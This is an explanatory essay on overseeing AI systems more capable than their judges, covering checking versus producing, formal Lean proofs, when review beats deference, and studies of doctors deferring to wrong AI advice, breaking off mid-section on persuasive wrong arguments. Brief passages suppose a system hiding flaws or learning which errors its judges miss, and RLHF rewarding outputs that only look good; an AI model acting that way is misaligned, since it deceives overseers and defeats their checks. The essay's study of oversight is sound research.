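# When the overseer is less competent than the system being overseen

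## What does it mean for an overseer to be less competent than the system?

In human oversight of AI, people check what AI systems produce and decide whether to accept it. Whoever makes that decision, usually a person but sometimes another model, is the overseer, or judge. For a long time, the judge could do the task about as well as the machine. For example, someone who checks whether a program has labelled a photograph correctly could have written the label. Current systems write proofs and research reports that most of their users could not have written. A judge in that position faces a competence gap, the difference between what the system can do on a task and what the judge can do unaided.

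Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep judgments of AI outputs accurate as the systems surpass their judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term, whose meaning has shifted a little. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of training AI well with limited human attention. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had in mind systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Extra attention may not help much with such systems, since a judge who cannot follow an argument may still not understand it after rereading it.

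A case from April 2026 illustrates such a judge's position. Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old open problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model answered his single prompt with a proof. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Price describes it as "what looked like a right solution". He could not have produced the proof and was not well placed to check it, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted specialists. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had earlier got stuck on the same problem, called the raw text "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to sift through it.

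The proof was right, but a wrong proof from the same model might have looked right to Price too. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams says that AI models can produce something that looks "pretty convincing" and that checking it for mistakes takes a lot of time.

People use such verdicts to decide whether to rely on an answer and to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Someone who relies on a wrong answer suffers the consequences of that answer, whereas a mistake that raters make regularly becomes part of what the model learns to aim for. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that this sort of feedback ends up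 rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good.

It also matters why the judge is less competent than the system. Sometimes the system has seen a text or a fact that the judge has not, and showing it to the judge closes this information gap. A skill gap remains even when both have the same information. Price had the whole proof on his screen, so his was a skill gap.

Experimenters often use an information gap to stand in for a skill gap because it is easier to arrange. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual set-up, in which the "expert" has read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the "non-expert" judge has not. Two AI systems debate the story before the judge, using verified quotations, to test whether the judge can reach the expert's accuracy. This kind of test is called sandwiching. Other experiments use closed-book science exam questions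 for which the judge lacks the training. The two gaps differ because a judge can use a quotation to settle a dispute about a story, but a person who knows no chemistry can't use one to tell whether a step in a chemical derivation is valid.

### Producing and checking

Checking an answer often takes less ability than producing one, which gives a weaker judge some hope of overseeing a stronger system. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled-in grid means reading along the rows, columns and boxes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing involves searching a vast space of possibilities and checking does not. Anyone who can check can in principle also produce, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference lies in how much work the search takes. Whether there is always a shortcut around that search is the P versus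 NP question in computer science.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the addition. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

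How hard an answer is to check depends a lot on what the system supplies with it. Suppose a system states that 8,051 is the product of two primes. A judge with only that sentence has to search for the factors, but if the system adds "83 and 97", the judge needs only one multiplication. Wei makes a similar point about answer keys and software tests, which take hard work to prepare but make every later check quick. Checking is also easier when the judge is looking for a flaw than when the judge has to rule out all flaws. One bad line is enough to show that a program has a bug. To show that it has none, the judge must consider every line and every input, and a system trying to hide a flaw would need only one place where the judge would miss it.

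### An easy case and a hard one

Mathematics is the most favourable field for a weak judge because it has proof assistants. Lean, the best known of them, is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Barreto used software to translate Price's proof into Lean, and after that nobody had to judge it by how it looked.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example of a result that people can check without reading the whole proof. When Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles spent a year trying to fix. The proof published in 1995 ran to 129 pages. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents, AI systems made by the company Anthropic, wrote a complete proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that this took 11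 days and 13 million lines. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, adds that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except one line, the statement of the theorem. To know whether the theorem holds, a person only needs to confirm that this line says what Fermat said and that the proof assumes nothing improper. A comparison program matched the statement to the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

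That remaining job is small, but a judge can still get it wrong. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a tiny bogus "proof" of the same theorem, which exploited a bug in Lean's handling of text. Lean marked it as checked, but according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a request for the list of axioms turned up a fourth one, which amounts to trusting Lean's compiler. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. A judge who relied only on Lean's mark would have accepted the bogus proof and missed the reason for doubt in the list of axioms.

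A more common mistake is to read too much into Lean's approval. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates the claim (what an author states), the artefact (what the computer runs) and the verdict (what the computer reports). Lean guarantees the step from artefact to verdict but does not check whether the artefact matches the claim. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a user gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, although the user's own proof was still wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also reports mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written proof requires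 four extra derivatives where the Lean version requires five. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen do not say that the written proof is wrong, only that Lean's approval of the theorem does not extend to it.

No program can check a long research report the way Lean checks a proof. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that checking a single claim can take hours and that one report may contain hundreds. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that the cited sources did not support 10–20% of claims in AI-written financial research. One report stated that the British competition authority had closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Anyone can catch this error by opening the link, but a reader would have to open every link in the report to find all such errors.

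Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists choose reports on questions from their own fields and check claims in them. The claims included hidden test claims with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right. Four in five test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed or mislabelled at least about a quarter of the errors. When AI agents instead disputed the existing labels with evidence, and the specialists only had to rule on the disputes, accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9%.

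Medical plans add a further difficulty, since a plan can be technically sound and still be the wrong plan. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers would catch such plans in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*. They had software draw up radiotherapy plans for 20 prostate cancer patients and gave it a wrong prescription, or a non-standard safety margin around the target, for five of them. Five medical physicists then reviewed the plans. They had every relevant skill but lacked information, because they did not see the original request forms showing what the doctor had asked for.

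### When does review beat deference?

A judge who knows less than the system can always defer, accepting an answer because the system gave it. A judge who always defers is right exactly as often as the system, which is hard to beat, and a judge who reviews answers is only useful if they are right more often than that. Deference still sounds like a failure of oversight, and psychologists call it automation bias when a person defers against other available evidence.

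Whether review helps depends on how often each of four outcomes occurs. Let *a* be the system's accuracy. The catch rate *c* is the share of the system's wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the false alarm rate *f* is the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. The table gives each outcome as a share of all answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System right | right answer kept: *a*(1 − *f*) | right answer lost: *af* |
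| System wrong | error missed: (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) | error caught: (1 − *a*)*c* |

Suppose that each question has only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one yields the right one. Accuracy after review is then the sum of the two good outcomes, *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Under deference it is simply *a*. Review comes out ahead when (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*, in other words when

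*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The condition is harder to meet when there are more than two possible answers, because *c* can then include only the errors that the judge corrects. A judge can know that a date is wrong without knowing the correct one.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A judge then corrects 30% of the 50 wrong answers, which adds 15 right answers, and overturns 2% of the 950 right ones, which removes 19. The final count is 946, four fewer than without the judge. The judge is fairly discerning, since it is 15 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers are 19 times as common, so most of its 34 rejections are of right answers. If the system were right only 90% of the time, the same judge would correct 30 answers and wrongly overturn 18, improving the total.

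The required ratio climbs steeply as systems improve:

| System's accuracy | *c*/*f* must exceed | Most false alarms a judge with a 30% catch rate can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

Human judges can do worse than they would by always deferring to the system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question a language model whose initial answers were right three times out of four. The participants scored 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every initial answer. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall score then implies a false alarm rate of about 18%. The ratio of catch rate to false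 alarm rate was therefore roughly 2.1, and they needed 3 to match deferring. The catch rate somewhat overstates their ability to spot errors, since in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

The loss was larger in a lie-detection study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). People who saw the predictions of a model with about 90% accuracy were right 76% of the time. They would have been right 89% of the time if they had always followed the model, so they must have overturned at least 15% of its correct predictions.

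The comparison so far treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed choosing between a human and a machine by expected value, which weights each one's misses and false alarms by the harm they do and accounts for how often failures occur. Applied to review, this means that if a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio shrinks by a factor of *k*. The judge who turned 950 right answers into 946 is worth having once a missed error is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the ratio needed at 95% accuracy drops from 19 to 1.9. For a radiotherapy plan the factor could be far higher, because a false alarm may mean a second look and a short delay, while a miss may mean the wrong dose. The calculation should also include the reviewer's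 time.

Deference also has a problem, because somebody has to know the system's accuracy, *a*. If the system labels photographs, people can check a thousand labels and count how many are correct. If no available judge can reliably check the answers, the count depends on the same judgment that is in question, which Recchia and colleagues describe as a potential "dependency trap". An accuracy figure for such a system usually comes from questions that people were able to check, so a judge who defers because of that figure is assuming that the system does equally well on the rest.

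## Do experts defer less than novices to a decision aid that is wrong?

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Many experiments with such aids come from medicine, where the doctor is the overseer. In these experiments, doctors at very different stages of training do the same task, and researchers can usually establish the right answer.

Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that researchers first described automation bias (deferring to a machine against other available evidence) in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision aids. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error is failing to act because the machine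 gave no prompt. Sánchez describes an example of omission in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. If an experiment uses only wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether an overseer who rejects it recognized the error or simply distrusts machines. The useful experiments therefore include both right and wrong advice.

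### Accuracy under wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

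When the AI's suggestion was right, the three experience groups did about equally well, choosing the correct category 80% to 82% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70% on the set of 40 mammograms. The radiologists' overall rates work out to about 71% for the most experienced and 62% for the least experienced, so only the most experienced group did better than copying, by about one percentage point.

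Training made a much bigger difference in a second breast-imaging experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents (doctors training as radiologists) 15 invented cases written by ChatGPT. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong half of the time. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, the drop was from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed. Across all cases, they recommended the right next step 90.7% of the time when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

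This may be partly because the residents read written descriptions of images, so anyone who knew the classification rules could apply them to the text and see that the estimate did not fit. Dratsch's radiologists had to find the evidence in the image themselves. The wrong estimates given to the residents were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents' experiment therefore suggests that training protects well against errors that plainly conflict with something the expert knows, but ten residents per group are too few to establish how well.

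Results from other specialties are less encouraging. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) found that good AI could help non-expert clinicians, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. The radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The gap was about 38 points for the other doctors, so expertise did not narrow it.

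Expertise raised accuracy with both right and wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% were wrong both times. These shares imply that, when the advice was wrong, radiologists reached the right diagnosis in about 50% of cases and the other doctors in about 38%. Adding each group's gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice gives roughly 90% and 75% for right advice, so the radiologists led by a similar margin in both conditions.

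### Being better at the task or harder to mislead

Gaube's results show why accuracy under wrong advice is an awkward measure of deference. A novice who gives a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice may have followed the advice, or may have been unable to read the X-ray anyway. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know what the same person would have answered without the advice.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden whether each of 21 photographs of children's eardrums showed an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. The participants then judged the same photographs again in a new order, this time with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. For three photographs, these probabilities favoured a wrong diagnosis.

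On those three, doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 36% with the aid, about twice the students' 17%. But they had also done better without it, at 56% compared with 35%. Experience gave no protection when the loss is measured in percentage points. The most experienced doctors lost 20 points with the aid and the students lost 18, while the two groups in between lost 16 and 15.

That count is a little unfair to the experienced doctors, because people who start with more right answers can lose more of them. Another measure is how often people gave up a right answer when the aid contradicted it. Across all participants, this happened in 174 of 322 cases, or 54%. Hedman and colleagues' figures imply about 47% for the most experienced doctors and 55% for those with five years' experience or less. This difference is small and based on only three photographs.

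The participants were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad. When they had been wrong and the aid was right, they corrected their answer in 784 of 1,530 cases, or 51%. They switched to a bad suggestion about as often. The three photographs were harder than the others even without the aid, so participants may have been less sure of their answers to them.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real AI system and did not plan its errors. The system had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 arm and hand examinations in the experiment. When it was wrong, its feedback lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4% among 54 student radiographers and from 68.6% to 64.3% among 40 qualified ones. The students reported changing their minds after 33% of the system's diagnoses, compared with 19% for the qualified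 radiographers. Each participant saw only three examinations, and the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

The table compares final accuracy when the advice was right and when it was wrong. For the two experiments that measured it, the last column gives the same people's accuracy without the aid on the cases where its advice was wrong. The figures for Gaube and colleagues are the approximate ones worked out above.

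| Experiment | Group | Advice right | Advice wrong | No aid, same cases as "advice wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | – |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | – |
| | Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | – |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, written breast-imaging cases | Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | – |
| | Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | – |
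| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | Other doctors | about 75% | about 38% | – |
| | Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | – |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | Medical students | 83% | 17% | 35% |
| | Up to 5 years | 81% | 24% | 40% |
| | 6–10 years | 83% | 27% | 42% |
| | 11 years or more | 87% | 36% | 56% |
| Rainey and colleagues, arm and hand X-rays | Student radiographers | 57.3% | 49.4% | 59.0% |
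| | Qualified radiographers | 65.2% | 64.3% | 68.6% |

In all five experiments, the more experienced people were more often right when the advice was wrong. Much of that difference comes from their greater skill at the task. The evidence that they are also harder to mislead is strong only for the residents who read written cases.

### Experiments in which experience did not help

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies. Ten examined whether expertise changed how clinicians responded to an AI system's advice. Five found that experts agreed with the system less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Experts who agree less often may not be harder to mislead, since they may also be rejecting correct advice. Only two studies in the review reported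 that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a good aid breaks down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96%, but the experimenters made it fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten. For those last ten, the display did not match the sound.

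Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the aid gave the wrong one every time, so anyone who had realised this could have scored 100% by doing the opposite. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

Schlicker and colleagues report that experience did not affect these results, but an experiment with 11 experienced physicians could easily miss a moderate effect. The participants also came from many specialties, and few were cardiologists, so years of practice may not have made them especially good at interpreting heart sounds.

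The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy meant to make people treat advice as one more piece of evidence instead of starting from it. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. In the last block these participants did worse than the others, at 52% compared with 65%. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the four blocks, so they must have been abandoning correct ones. Their confidence in their initial answers had dropped sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

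*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which judging first helped trainee teachers resist bad advice. But Hedman's participants also answered every question before they saw the aid, and they still gave up more than half of the right answers that it contradicted. Answering first is probably not enough to prevent deference when the machine seems more trustworthy.

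Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, so specialist knowledge could not help. A supposed AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat. They still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

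In a second experiment, with 118 different physicians, the drug had no effect, but the physicians still rated it at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training had not made the physicians noticeably better at learning from evidence that contradicted the system. However, the physicians knew nothing about the disease that could have made them suspect the labels, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring may have been a sensible response to that uncertainty.

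This fits the results for the residents. Expertise seems to help when an expert knows something specific that conflicts with the wrong answer. A medical degree or a long career is less useful without that knowledge.

### When experts reject good advice

People who trust their own knowledge can reject a machine's advice when it is right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more likely to be misled by incorrect advice.

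For *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. In 16% of all assessments, the endoscopist's final diagnosis was wrong although the AI was right. When their initial diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, experts corrected 16 of 57 diagnoses (28%) and non-experts corrected 70 of 183 (38%).

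The experts' greater reluctance did not help them when the AI was wrong. They abandoned 5 of the 18 correct diagnoses that it contradicted (28%), and the non-experts abandoned 15 of 52 (29%). The comparison included only four experts, so one unusually stubborn person could account for much of their greater reluctance.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals, and from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts. Professionals who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85% of the time, compared with 67% for non-experts. But the professionals were also less likely to accept correct advice. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they accepted its answer 10% of the time, compared with 31% for non-experts.

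The two tasks were different, so the contrast may have little to do with expertise. But the pattern also appeared within the art task, where people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of about −0.42). Anyone can raise their catch rate by taking less advice overall, but this also raises their false alarm rate.

Some experts are better than novices at judging when to rely on an aid. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied a quiz competition in which players decided when to rely on an AI assistant. The gap between players' trust and the AI's actual reliability was 8% for highly skilled players and 22% for less skilled ones. The highly skilled players still missed a chance to benefit from the AI 3.9% of the time and made an error by following it 1.7% of the time.

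An expert may gain nothing from an aid without being averse to it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at four levels of experience to diagnose five cases of rare blood disease each. The physicians answered first alone, then after seeing ten candidate diagnoses from ChatGPT, and again after reading its reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved so much that the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The blood specialists did not improve significantly, but they had started from a high level and had less to gain.

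Yu and colleagues also report that when ChatGPT's list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse. This is poor evidence of automation bias, because a list without the right diagnosis was unlikely to lead anyone to it, and the analysis grouped unchanged answers with worse ones.

### Noticing an error and overriding it

To catch a wrong answer, an overseer has to notice the error and then act on it. Gaube and colleagues measured both by asking the doctors to rate the quality of the advice and make a diagnosis. The radiologists were better at recognising wrong advice. They rated it one point lower than correct advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. But wrong advice reduced the radiologists' accuracy by about as much as it reduced the other doctors'.

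Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from an AI than to advice labeled as coming from a human, although human experts had written all of it. This looks like algorithm aversion, but their diagnoses were about as accurate under either label. One explanation Gaube and colleagues offer is that the doctors saw the advice before forming their own view, which may have anchored them to one diagnosis and led them to look for features that supported it. A doctor can do this while feeling uneasy about the advice, and the doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses.

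People can also express more trust in an aid but follow it less. In an experiment on investment advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with more investment expertise expressed more moral trust in the AI than people with less, but moved less towards its recommendations. People also do not always feel less sure when an aid is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not track the aid's accuracy.

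In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied noticing and overriding in a different order. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 educational videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the analysis included 26 of these errors.

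The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, so their catch rate was 4.4 times their false alarm rate. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, which means they missed 45% of even the largest errors. By the arithmetic of the previous section, overriding the AI whenever they disagreed would beat simple deference only if the AI were right less than about 81% of the time and the experts replaced every error they caught with the right score.

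The experts scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, and they seldom changed their ratings afterwards. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Because they had already made their own judgments, keeping a rating was often the right response to a planted error, and it protected their scores even when they didn't notice the error. It also made them slow to use correct advice, although their average error still fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 on the scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered.

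Gaube's radiologists noticed bad advice but still did worse because of it, while Dong's experts missed most of the planted errors and usually kept their original scores. The difference is probably due in part to Dong's experts having their own answers to fall back on. An overseer who could not have done the task alone has no such answer. If they doubt the system, they can only accept its answer anyway or reject it without knowing what should replace it.

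In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the advanced residents both noticed that the risk estimates were wrong and overrode them. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was one on a scale from one to five, and their accuracy held up, while the early-stage residents had a median confidence of three and their accuracy fell sharply. The advanced residents knew enough to see that the estimate was wrong and to identify the right next step.

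### How far the results carry over

In most of these experiments, the researchers invented the aid's errors and made them far more common than they would be in a system hospitals use. The advice was wrong for 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms, a quarter of Gaube's X-rays and half of the residents' cases. They needed frequent errors because an aid that errs once in a hundred cases would give 27 radiologists very few to catch. But frequent errors also give people a chance to become suspicious, which a highly reliable system would not, so the experiments may understate how much doctors defer. They may also overstate it, because a wrong answer harmed no patient and doctors may check more carefully when it could. Sánchez therefore treats Dratsch's result as evidence that radiologists at all levels are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much accuracy they would lose in routine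 screening.

Years of experience are also only a rough measure of skill. Roser's experts had practised for 15 years on average and the non-experts for 10, a small difference. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues came closer to measuring the relevant skill, because all of their advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Training helped most in their experiment. Comparisons based on years alone may therefore understate how much expertise in the task can help.

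They may overstate it because nobody designed the errors to get past an expert. The researchers typically picked a wrong category or probability, and Rainey's system made its own mistakes. Two of Gaube's X-rays come closest to a harder test. They showed disease where readers often overlook it, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and accuracy on both was much lower with wrong advice than with right advice. A system that had learned which errors its judges tend to miss would give them many more such cases.

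## Does expertise protect against a wrong answer that is well argued?

Most of the doctors in the previous section saw a wrong category or probability with little or no explanation. A language model that gives a wrong answer usually explains it, often at length and in the vocabulary of the field. An expert might spot the error in the explanation, or might find it more convincing than a layperson would because much of it is familiar and true.

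### Visible errors and well-argued errors

Whether a judge catches a wrong answer depends partly on how easy the error is to notice and how persuasive the system's argument would be to someone who did not already know better.

Suppose an AI system recommends a dose of a drug, either as a bare number or with a paragraph about body weight, absorption and clinical trials. If the dose were ten times the maximum printed on the packet, the paragraph would probably not persuade a pharmacist, who would compare the number with the packet. An error is much harder to notice when the dose suits most patients but not this one, whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, and the kidney test is several pages back in the notes. Every sentence of the paragraph could then be true and the dose would still be wrong.

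A system arguing for a false answer can hide the error by directing the judge's attention elsewhere. But it also has to make claims beyond the answer itself, and the judge may detect the error by recognising one of them as false.

### Two hypotheses about expertise

One hypothesis is that expertise protects against arguments for false conclusions in general. On this view, any such argument must contain a false statement, a bad inference or an important omission, and an expert knows enough to find the flaw, however persuasive the rest is.

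According to the narrow-protection hypothesis, experts notice errors that their training makes obvious, but they are no better than novices at resisting a wrong argument built from plausible specialist claims unless they happen to know the fact that refutes it. Such an argument might even persuade experts more easily, since a novice who can't follow it may ignore it.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling decisions under uncertainty, helps clarify what each hypothesis predicts. In this model, the judge finds each answer suspicious to some degree and rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but some right answers look more suspicious than some wrong ones. Psychologists call the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, *d′* ("d-prime"). A judge with a *d′* of zero cannot tell right answers from wrong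 ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. Every judge sets a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate. A strong argument makes wrong answers look less suspicious to the novice. If protection is broad, the argument lowers the expert's *d′* only as much as it lowers the novice's. If protection is narrow, the argument lowers the expert's *d′* to the novice's level.

| Judge (invented numbers) | Catch rate, poorly argued errors | Catch rate, well-argued errors |
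|---|---|---|
| Novice | 39% (*d′* = 1.0) | 16% (*d′* = 0.3) |
| Expert, if protection is broad | 89% (*d′* = 2.5) | 70% (*d′* = 1.8) |
| Expert, if protection is narrow | 89% (*d′* = 2.5) | 16% (*d′* = 0.3) |

An experiment that uses only poorly argued errors would find the expert far ahead under either hypothesis, so it could not show which is correct. The practical difference between the hypotheses could be large. Suppose the system answers two-choice questions, is right 80% of the time and argues well for all its mistakes. Reviewing its answers is then better than accepting them all only if the reviewer's catch rate is more than four times the false alarm rate. The ratio is seven for the expert with broad protection but only 1.6 for the expert with narrow protection, who would do better to accept every answer.

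An experiment also has to include well-argued right answers, because a persuasive argument might just make the judge more likely to accept any answer, which would lower both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that students who were almost certain of a right answer gave it up about half of the time after a language model argued against it. In each of the four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions that people often get wrong, covering physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The average score in the first two experiments was 49%, no better than guessing.

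Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. To give it a track record, they had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's answer. The table shows the share of people who switched to the model's answer in that conversation.

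| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Last question | Model always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students | Yes | One they were confidently right about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: 97 students | No | One they were confidently right about | 38% | – | 48% |
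| 4: 140 adults online | Yes | One they were confidently right or wrong about | 90% | 55% | – |

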